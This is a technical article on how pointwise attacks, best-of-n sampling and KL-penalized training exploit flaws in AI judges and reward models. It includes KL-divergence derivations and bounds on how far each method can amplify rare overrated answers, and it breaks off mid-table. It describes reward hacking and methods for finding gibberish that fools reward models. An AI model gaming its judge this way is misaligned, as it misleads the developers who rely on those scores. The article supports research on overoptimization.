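# Best-of-n sampling between single-input attacks and policy optimization on AI judges

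## Three ways to optimize against a judge

A judge is a model that grades another model's outputs. The grades determine which outputs a system returns or learns to produce. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Training a language model takes far more grades than people can supply, and a system that drafts twenty answers and returns the best one needs a grade for every draft.

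Optimizing against a judge means changing a system's outputs to raise the judge's score. A pointwise attack searches for a single input that the judge badly overrates. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Policy optimization trains the language model so that its answers score higher on average. All three can produce bad outputs by exploiting the same mistakes in the judge, but some find a given mistake more easily than others.

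### Scores and what they stand for

Many judges are reward models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build one. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks people which answer they prefer, and trains a language model that outputs a single number to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 is meaningless without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

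Other judges are general language models that a developer prompts to grade. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies such judges that accept or reject an answer after comparing it with a reference solution. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks where no rule can check the answer and its assessment by the judge is the only training signal.

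The proxy score is the score from the judge being optimized against, and true quality is what that judge ought to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sets out a formal model in which nobody observes true quality and the developer has only a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Experimenters need a stand-in for true quality to measure how far the proxy score diverges from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human graders and calls its output the gold score. Other experiments use human ratings or a correctness check. The stand-in has faults too, since human graders can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted.

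Overoptimization happens when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Scoring errors do damage only when they put a worse answer above a better one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the one with the highest score does no harm.

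A judge learns from typical answers, so it can rank those well and still make such errors on unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, although the extra words add nothing beyond some length that the data never covered. Ordinary testing won't necessarily reveal this. If a judge overrates a pattern found in one answer in a million, a test on 10,000 fresh pairs of answers has about a 2% chance of containing the pattern even once. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that, for learned models in general, error on held-out data need not expose the ways in which a model fails. It also classes adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, as an instance of Goodhart's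 law.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that when a judge supplies the training signal, exploiting the judge is part of the training objective. The "adversary" may then be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's weights step by step, rather than a person. This is a good reason to borrow from the literature on adversarial robustness, but gradient descent on a policy won't necessarily find the exploits that a determined attacker would.

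### The pointwise attack

Much of the robustness literature grew up around image classifiers, and its standard model of an attack is the norm-bounded perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalize it as follows. Take an image x with correct label y, and let S be the set of changes the attacker may make to it. A common choice of S allows any change in which no pixel moves by more than ε. The attacker then looks for

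max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and L for its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed image if the step went outside S, and repeats.

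The radius ε of the ball around the given image is commonly called the adversary's budget (*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, 2023). The radius was originally kept small so that people couldn't see the change, in which case the correct label must still be y and any other output is a mistake. A classifier is robust at x if nothing inside the ball changes its output, but this guarantees nothing about images outside the ball.

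For judges of text, the radius loses most of its meaning. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit, but it can turn a true answer into a false one, so a judge *should* change its score. Often there is also no given answer to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues describe how much freedom an attacker can have. Under the tightest rule, the attacker starts with a given input and can make only changes that nobody could detect. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks real, or any input that carries some required content, and the loosest allows any input at all. Attacks on judges tend to follow the looser rules. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) defines its attack as finding responses that score highly and lie outside the ordinary distribution of answers, and contrasts this with perturbing an existing input.

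With no radius, the attacker is limited by access and effort. A white-box attacker has the judge's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the scores, perhaps a limited number of times. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) needed only scores to find nonsense that a leading reward model overrates. The same model gives random nonsense low scores, so finding the overrated kind takes a search.

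Both Bukharin's group and Zhang's group search by training a language model with reinforcement learning, which can make a pointwise attack look like policy optimization. Pointwise attacks and policy optimization differ in what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues want a text that scores highly, whether or not any model would ever have written it. They put a fixed scrambling of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) between their attacking model and the judge, so that fluent text becomes gibberish before the judge scores it. They also switch off any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

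### Pressure on a whole policy

Best-of-n and policy optimization both start from a base policy, the language model before any optimization against the judge. The base policy gives a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and each method produces a new distribution. Researchers mostly measure how far the new distribution is from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

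Suppose that for some prompt the base policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and that the judge prefers the flattering one. Someone trains the model until each answer comes up half the time. The probability ratio of an answer is its new probability divided by its old one, so it is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the flattering answer and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the plain one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of the *new* policy:

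0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56 ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It is not symmetric, so moving from the even split to 90/10 would give a different value, 0.37 nats. If training had continued until the model always flattered, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law gives the general version of this last case. When a policy is restricted to a subset of its outputs, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base policy's output falls in that subset.

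A pointwise attacker is not penalized for distance from the base policy, however large. A policy that always gave one particular answer with a base probability of one in a million would be 13.8 nats from the base. An attacker might instead find a string of fifty gibberish tokens, each of which the base policy would choose one time in 100,000. A policy that always printed that string would be about 576 nats away.

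Best-of-n is the simplest way to shift a policy toward higher proxy scores, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It draws n answers independently from the base policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The method uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which answer it returns.

Policy optimization does change the weights, usually by reinforcement learning. The model samples answers, the judge scores them, an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round samples from the updated model. Developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training then maximizes

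average proxy score − τ × KL divergence from the base policy,

where τ is the price of one nat. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy. It takes each answer's base probability, multiplies it by e^(score/τ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example above, let the flattering answer score one point more than the plain one. At τ ≈ 0.455 the factor e^(1/τ) equals 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so the 50/50 policy is the tilted policy at that price. Actual training only approximates the tilted policy.

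Without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the answers the judge scores highest. Training rarely gets that far, because it stops after some number of steps and many algorithms also cap how far a single update can move the model. Training can also miss a flaw in the judge altogether. Lyu and colleagues point out that training reinforces a pattern only if the policy samples it *and* the judge rewards it, and they call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. An auditor who tests only the judge can therefore focus on the wrong flaw. Suppose a judge accepts one worthless pattern 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the policy writes the first once in 100,000 answers and the second once in a hundred. With 256 answers in each training step, the second pattern earns at least one reward in slightly more than half of the steps, while the first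 takes about 430 steps on average to earn its first reward.

| | Pointwise attack | Best-of-n | Policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer chooses | One input | A selection rule: keep the top-scored of n draws | A distribution over answers |
| What limits it | A radius around a given input, or the number of queries | n | KL divergence (as a penalty or a cap) or the number of training steps |
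| Access to the judge | Gradients, or scores for texts of the attacker's choosing | A ranking of n sampled answers per prompt | Scores for the policy's own samples throughout training |
| Can it produce outputs the base policy almost never gives? | Yes, including text no model would write | Only if n is large enough for one to turn up among the draws | Yes, by degrees, since each round samples from a policy that has already moved |

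### Why best-of-n lies between the others

At n = 1, best-of-n is the base policy. We can measure the effect of increasing n by the selected answer's score quantile, which is the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that the judge scores lower. The best of n draws falls below quantile 0.95 only if every draw does, which has probability 0.95^n, or about 0.6% for n = 100. The same argument works for any quantile below 1, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses it to prove that the selected answer's quantile tends to 1 as n increases. On average, the quantile falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1).

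With enough draws, best-of-n returns the answer that the judge scores highest among all those the base policy can produce, which makes it a pointwise attack limited to that policy's possible outputs.

Taken literally, this restriction rules out hardly anything. As Wahi notes, a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some positive probability unless the sampling procedure excludes it, so with enough samples, best-of-n could find even the gibberish. But drawing the fifty-token string above would take around 10^250 samples. The sampling budget is therefore the restriction that matters. At any n that someone could pay for, best-of-n finds the kinds of answer that the base policy gives at least about once in every n draws, and it usually misses anything much rarer. Training depends less on luck, because a pattern that earns a few early rewards becomes more common in the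 next round of samples, but the pattern still has to appear once before training can reinforce it.

At finite n, best-of-n resembles a trained policy. Run repeatedly on the same prompt, it returns different answers with definite frequencies, and those frequencies are a policy in the same sense as a trained model's. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) gives a closed formula for the probability of each answer when no two answers have the same score. The two-answer example doesn't need the formula, because best-of-n returns the plain answer only if all n draws are plain, which happens with probability 0.9^n. At n = 7 that is 48%, so best-of-7 returns the flattering answer 52% of the time, and its divergence from the base policy is 0.56 nats. The trained model returned the flattering answer 50% of the time, with a divergence of 0.51 nats. The two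 would be hard to tell apart from their outputs alone. For realistic answer sets too, the divergence of best-of-n can be calculated from n, and it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

With only two possible answers, though, a policy has one number to adjust, so any two policies that both favour the flattering answer and are equally far from the base policy must be identical. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, so best-of-n and a trained model can be the same distance from the base policy in nats but favour different answers. Wahi shows that distance alone doesn't determine which method is more vulnerable. That depends on where the judge's mistakes are and which of them each method makes more likely.

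## Mathematical results: what best-of-n costs in KL divergence

Researchers usually take the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy to be ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This formula depends only on n, so at n = 64 it gives 3.17 nats however accurate the judge is. It is exact only if the base policy almost never writes the same answer twice and the judge almost never gives two answers the same score. Otherwise the true divergence is lower, sometimes by a lot.

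### Deriving the formula

Replacing each answer's score with its score quantile u leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n still chooses the same answer. If the base policy gives each individual answer negligible probability and no two answers have the same score, the quantile of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1, since 30% of answers fall below quantile 0.3, and likewise for every other quantile.

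As explained earlier, the best of n draws falls below quantile u with probability u^n. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is the density of the selected answer's quantile. Under the base policy, this density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy. With n = 4, the ratio is 4 for the very best answers, 0.5 for the median answer and 0.004 for an answer at quantile 0.1.

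The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns:

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du.

Integration by parts shows that the remaining integral equals −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law offers a way to remember this: best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. Keeping exactly the top 1/n would give a KL divergence of ln n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is up to one nat lower because it sometimes returns answers from below the top 1/n. For large n, this happens about 37% of the time.

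| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Average score quantile of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence, and each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. The last row is there because OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

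*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) points out that a training run has to estimate its divergence from a limited sample of outputs. If training penalizes the estimated divergence, it can exploit errors in the estimate as well as errors in the judge. Best-of-n has no estimation errors to exploit because its divergence is known in advance.

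### When the same answer can turn up twice

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is only an upper bound when the set of possible answers is finite, although many papers have used it as an exact value. An answer with base probability p covers an interval of quantiles from a to a + p, and best-of-n returns it with probability (a + p)^n − a^n. The derivation above gives the top of this interval a higher probability ratio than the bottom, but the whole interval is one answer, so its actual ratio is the average over the interval. This averaging can lower the divergence but never raise it.

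The paper's simplest example has two equally likely answers, one of which the judge scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2^n. The divergence is therefore

ln 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

At n = 4 the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true value is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true value never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because even a policy that always returns the better answer only doubles that answer's probability. The formula's value grows without limit as n increases, so its error in this example does too.

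For a base policy with many possible answers, the same paper bounds the error by 2n(n − 1)C, where C is the probability that two independent draws are the same answer. C can't exceed the probability δ of the most likely answer, which gives the simpler bound 2n(n − 1)δ. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.008 nats at n = 64. At n = 1,000 the bound is 2 nats, but the actual error can be far smaller. With a million equally likely answers, it is less than a millionth of a nat.

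Whether a language model meets this condition depends on the prompt. The paper's experiments with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model include the question "What is the capital of France?", to which the model gives the same few answers repeatedly. For prompts like that one, the formula's values were already well above the better estimates when n was about 20. The prompts were hand-picked, so they show that the problem can arise with a real model but not how often it does. A long, open-ended answer is much less likely to come up twice.

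The paper also proposes an estimator that accounts for repeats. Let ε be the base policy's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. The estimate is

(1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε].

The estimate reduces to the usual formula when nε is tiny, because a second copy of the answer is unlikely, and approaches −ln ε, the KL divergence of always returning that answer, when nε is large. A developer can run best-of-n several times, look up the probability of each returned answer, and average the resulting estimates. In the two-answer example at n = 4, this gives 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that the average estimate never falls below the true divergence, but nobody has proved it.

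The estimate becomes noisy when a rare answer has the highest score. Another of the paper's examples has five possible answers. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common answers, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6. The divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats only when n is large enough for the rare answer to turn up regularly. Until then, a developer who runs best-of-n a few times will probably never see the rare answer and will have no sign that the divergence will rise sharply as n grows.

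### Judges with coarse scales

Tied scores have the same effect as repeated answers, and they are common when a language model grades on a scale of one to ten or only accepts or rejects. Suppose that 5% of the base policy's answers get the top mark and that best-of-n breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of every top-mark answer by the same factor. These answers can't make up more than 100% of the outputs, so the factor is at most 1/0.05 = 20, and answers with lower marks have smaller factors. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these factors, so it can't exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats, however large n is.

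The estimator's formula gives the exact divergence in this case if ε = 0.05 and no two scores below the top mark are equal.

| n | Formula (nats) | Two equally likely answers | 5% of answers share the top mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same factor of 20 in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* while studying what they call coverage, the average probability ratio over a policy's own outputs. For a policy that returns only top-scored answers in their original proportions, coverage is 1 divided by the total base probability of those answers.

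The maximum KL divergence is much lower when the judge is lenient. If the judge accepts 60% of answers and rejects the rest, best-of-n moves at most 0.51 nats from the base policy, however many answers are drawn. Reporting 5.91 nats for 1,000 answers drawn against such a judge would overstate the distance more than tenfold.

Because of the ceiling, the quality of the outputs also hardly changes with further draws once almost every returned answer has the top mark. If a fifth of the top-mark answers are exploits, about a fifth of the outputs will be exploits whether n is 1,000 or 60,000.

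These results assume that the tie-break carries no information about the answers. Returning the first tied answer is equivalent to choosing one at random, because the draws are independent. Preferring the longest tied answer, or asking a second judge, ranks answers that the first judge scored equally. This finer ranking raises or removes the ceiling, and best-of-n can then also exploit flaws in the tie-break rule.

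### Other measures of distance

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the upper bound in a different way that covers ties and infinite sets of answers. Applying a suitable function that never decreases to a random number from an exponential distribution can produce any distribution of scores. Such a function preserves order, so the top score among n draws is the same function applied to the largest of n exponential numbers. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence of best-of-n is at most that between the largest of n exponential numbers and a single one, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The proof requires best-of-n to return equally scored answers in their base proportions, as random tie-breaking does.

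The same argument works for many other measures of distance between distributions. The table gives some of Mroueh's upper bounds, which are exact when no answers repeat and no scores tie.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) · (1 − 1/n) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
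| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 31.3 | 499 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 | 992 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. At n = 64, best-of-n gives one such set 92 percentage points more probability than the base policy does. Chi-squared is coverage minus one, where coverage is the average factor by which best-of-n raises the probability of the answers it returns. At n = 1,000 that factor is about 500. The KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the base policy's outputs, and it is large because best-of-n almost never returns most of them.

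Best-of-n therefore seems to stay close to the base policy partly because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, not the ratio itself. A divergence of six nats sounds small even when the average ratio is 500. If the judge has a rare flaw, the ratio that matters is the one for answers that exploit it, and the average logarithm over all outputs can hide that ratio.

### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy

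Training with a KL penalty pushes the model toward the tilted policy, which multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/τ). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tilted policy is the only one that achieves the highest possible average score within a given limit on KL divergence. How closely best-of-n matches the tilted policy depends on what we count as the score.

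The match is closest when only the ranking counts. A policy's win rate is the probability that its answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy. This equals the policy's average score quantile, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound if ties count as half a win.

Gui and colleagues work out which policy has the highest win rate at a given divergence. Maximizing the win rate means maximizing the average quantile, so the optimal policy is a tilted policy with the quantile u in place of the score. It reweights answers by e^(c·u) for some constant c, whereas best-of-n reweights them by u^(n−1), but the two policies have almost identical win rates. At the divergence of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 achieves 66.7%. This is the largest gap for any n, and by n = 16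 it has shrunk to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The comparison assumes that the same score selects the answer and decides which answer wins. If the judge is flawed, an answer it overrates still counts as a win. Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as "essentially optimal". With a flawed judge, this means that it improves answers' ranking under the proxy score about as efficiently as any policy could, including by exploiting the judge's errors.

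Developers usually train on raw scores, though, and there the match is looser. The spacing between scores has no effect on best-of-n, but it does affect the tilted policy. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the exact condition for the two to coincide when scores are continuous. The score must have the form

b + τ(n − 1) · ln u,

where b is the highest possible score. Substituting this into e^(score/τ) gives a multiple of u^(n−1), which is the best-of-n weighting. A judge of this kind spaces its best answers closely together. Moving from the median to the very top earns no more than moving from quantile 0.25 to the median.

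A reward model's scores need not be spaced this way. If they instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting shifts the whole distribution upwards and leaves its spread unchanged. At 3.17 nats the shift is about 2.52σ, and Mroueh's results imply that no policy can gain more at that divergence. Best-of-64 has the same divergence but gains only about 2.34σ, and its scores have less than half the spread. The KL divergence of best-of-64 from the tilted policy is about 0.4 nats, which is small next to the 3.17 nats separating each from the base policy, but not negligible. Much of the difference lies among the very highest scores, which the tilted policy reaches more often.

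*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match between the two methods under assumptions it describes as strong. The corresponding τ is proportional to the spread of the scores and falls roughly as 1/√(2 ln n). Drawing more answers therefore acts like lowering the KL penalty, but the effect diminishes quickly.

Yang and colleagues prove a closer match for very long answers. They assume that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the judge's score is the sum of separate scores for each token. For answers of m tokens, they let n grow as e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by m, then tends to zero as m grows, although the total divergence could still increase. At 0.1 nats per token, this requires about 22,000 draws for an answer of 100 tokens and nearly 500 million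 for one of 200 tokens.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with scores that add up over neighbouring positions. This is a better description of how language models write, but an additive score still doesn't describe a judge that reads a whole proof and rejects it for one false step.

In small numerical cases, best-of-n is closer to the tilted policy than these theorems would suggest. Yang and colleagues generated random base policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed within 0.5 nats. Their rewards are logarithms of randomly generated probabilities. If those probabilities came from rescaled uniform draws, the rewards would almost exactly satisfy Balasundaram and Rameshwar's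 condition, so the choice of rewards may partly explain the result.

Mroueh gives a guarantee for finite n that requires scores to lie between −M and M, but doesn't require independent tokens or additive scores. It contains the factor e^(2M/τ), which grows so quickly as τ shrinks that the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful. For example, if scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, matching the tilted policy to ln 64 nats takes a τ of about 0.0115. The guarantee is then only that the two policies are less than about 10^77 nats apart.

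If the tilted policy is the ideal, one might ask why anyone settles for an approximation. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain that sampling from it token by token would require a sum over every possible continuation at each step, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. They propose a cheap substitute, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. Averaging the best-of-n density over this random n gives

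(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

When scores are uniform, a tilted policy also has the exponential in u, and the factor multiplying it here varies much more slowly than the exponential does. Khalaf and colleagues find that, for uniform scores, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same average score.

Plain best-of-n was already close by this measure, with an excess of at most about 0.023 nats, reached at n = 3. The practical gain from Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, so a developer can choose divergences between those of best-of-2 and best-of-3. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, because any set of scores can be converted to quantiles. That is true for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, which use only the ranking. But converting the scores changes the tilted policy, so a developer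 who trains on raw scores is aiming at a different policy from the one Best-of-Poisson approximates.

Soft best-of-n does use the raw scores. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), and it approaches the tilted policy as n grows. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues bound its divergence from the base policy by

ln[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/τ))].

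This bound never exceeds R/τ, however many answers the developer draws. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n and the bound becomes ln n, which is up to one nat looser than the usual formula.

An actual training run may end up further from the tilted policy than any of these selection methods. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy has the same KL divergence from the base policy as the tilted policy does, its KL divergence from the tilted policy equals its shortfall in average score divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, a run that falls 0.2 points short is 2 nats from the tilted policy. Yang and colleagues also note that in published experiments, best-of-n often gets a higher average score than trained policies at the same divergence. These experiments may understate best-of-n's advantage, because they usually calculate its divergence with the formula that overstates it. A trained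 policy that scores below best-of-n at equal divergence can't be the tilted policy, because no policy scores higher than the tilted policy at the same divergence. Best-of-n is thus often a good approximation of the ideal solution of KL-penalized training, but a trained model may not resemble either of them.

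## Mathematical results: how far each method can raise the chance of a rare flaw

Two policies can have the same KL divergence from the base policy and still give a particular bad answer at very different rates. KL divergence averages over all of a policy's outputs, so a policy can make one rare answer far more common while the divergence stays small. Best-of-n can't do this, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy.

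A flaw here is a kind of answer that the judge overrates, and p is the probability that a single draw from the base policy is of that kind.

### The n-fold limit

Best-of-n can only return an answer that it drew. All n draws avoid the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n returns a flawed answer with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Dividing by p shows that the probability ratio is at most n.

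The proof assumes nothing about the judge, so it holds even if an adversary designed the judge to pick the worst draw. It applies to a single string or a broad category of answers, with or without ties and repeated answers. If the judge always ranks flawed answers above all others, best-of-n returns a flawed answer with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The limit also applies to a judge's ranking errors. Let ε be the rate at which the judge's ranking of two random base-policy answers differs from their ranking by true quality, counting a tie in only one of the rankings as half a difference. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that this rate is at most nε when best-of-n supplies one of the two answers. A judge that misranks 0.1% of pairs can therefore overstate the win rate of best-of-16 by at most 1.6 percentage points.

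### What a KL budget allows

Now suppose that we know only a policy's KL divergence, D, and want to know how often it could give flawed answers. Let q be its probability of doing so. The cheapest way to reach q is to multiply the probability of every flawed answer by q/p and that of every other answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p), since changing the proportions within either group would only add divergence. The cost is

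q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Setting this equal to D and solving for q gives the highest rate of flawed answers that the budget allows.

Take a flaw with p = 10^−6. Best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, and by the usual formula its divergence is 5.91 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 5.91 nats gives the flaw about 48% of the time. It makes flawed answers roughly 478,000 times likelier, a log ratio of 13.08, and makes every other answer about half as likely, a log ratio of −0.65. The average is

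0.478 × 13.08 − 0.522 × 0.65 ≈ 5.91 nats.

Under best-of-1,000, no answer's log ratio can exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91, which is only one nat above the average. Many high-scoring answers each contribute a little to best-of-n's divergence, whereas nearly all of the other policy's divergence comes from the flaw.

The gap between best-of-n and the KL limit widens as the flaw gets rarer. At p = 10^−50, best-of-1,000 returns the flaw with probability at most 10^−47, while the KL budget still allows a rate of about 5%. For a very rare flaw, the permitted rate q is roughly D/ln(1/p), so it falls much more slowly than p. A pointwise attack that can find the flaw produces it every time, however small p is.

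A policy's average probability ratio, the coverage defined earlier, is a budget between these two. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from the worst-case ratio. Best-of-1,000 has a worst-case ratio of at most 1,000 and an average ratio of about 500. The table gives the highest probability of a flawed answer if we know only a policy's worst-case ratio, its average ratio or its KL divergence.

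| Base probability of the flaw | Best-of-1,000 | Any policy with an average ratio of 500 | Any policy with 5.91 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 10^−6 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 10^−12 | 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−5 | 0.23 |
| 10^−50 | 10^−47 | 2 × 10^−24 | 0.05 |

KL-penalized training can aim at exactly the 48% policy. If the judge scores the flaw 1 and everything else 0, that policy is the tilted policy at τ ≈ 0.073. But training would first have to sample this one-in-a-million flaw, which takes about 3,900 steps on average at 256 answers per step. A flaw with p = 10^−50 won't appear unless training first moves the policy towards it by rewarding something similar.

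Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured a real case that is more extreme than any row of the table. They ran a gradient-based search for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scores highly. The best sequence it found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, so best-of-n would need around 10^582 draws to come across it. A policy that printed this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would have a KL divergence of

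0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats.

This would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues note that a policy could gain far more with the same divergence by favouring the high-scoring answers that the model already gives. A KL limit therefore permits very rare exploits, but making one more likely improves the optimizer's objective only if the exploit's score is high enough to justify the added divergence.

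### Which flaws come to the surface

Under the n-fold limit, flaws much rarer than one in n stay rare, but more common ones can become frequent. Suppose one base-policy answer in a thousand has a flaw that always gets the top score. Best-of-10 returns a flawed answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. At n = 10,000, nearly every returned answer has the flaw.

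The chance that best-of-n selects a flawed answer depends on np, the expected number of flawed answers among the n draws. If the judge scores the flaw highest, a flawed answer wins whenever one is drawn. This is almost certain at np = 10, but the chance is 63% at np = 1 and only 1% at np = 0.01. The flaw goes from rarely selected to almost always selected over a roughly hundredfold range of n centred on 1/p.

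When a judge has several flaws, the outcome at a given n depends mostly on those with a frequency near 1/n. A rarer flaw might score higher, but it is usually missing from the n samples. A more common flaw is no longer selected once the samples include a rarer flaw with a higher score.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives an example that shows the handover. The base policy has 200 possible answers. The three highest-scored have probabilities 10^−5, 10^−3 and 10^−1, in descending order of score. The other 197 share the remaining probability equally. The paper uses the example to study KL divergence. Here we treat the top two answers, which are also the rarest, as exploits and the third as a good answer. The exact frequencies are as follows.

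| n | Good answer (p = 0.1) | Common exploit (p = 0.001) | Rare exploit (p = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% |
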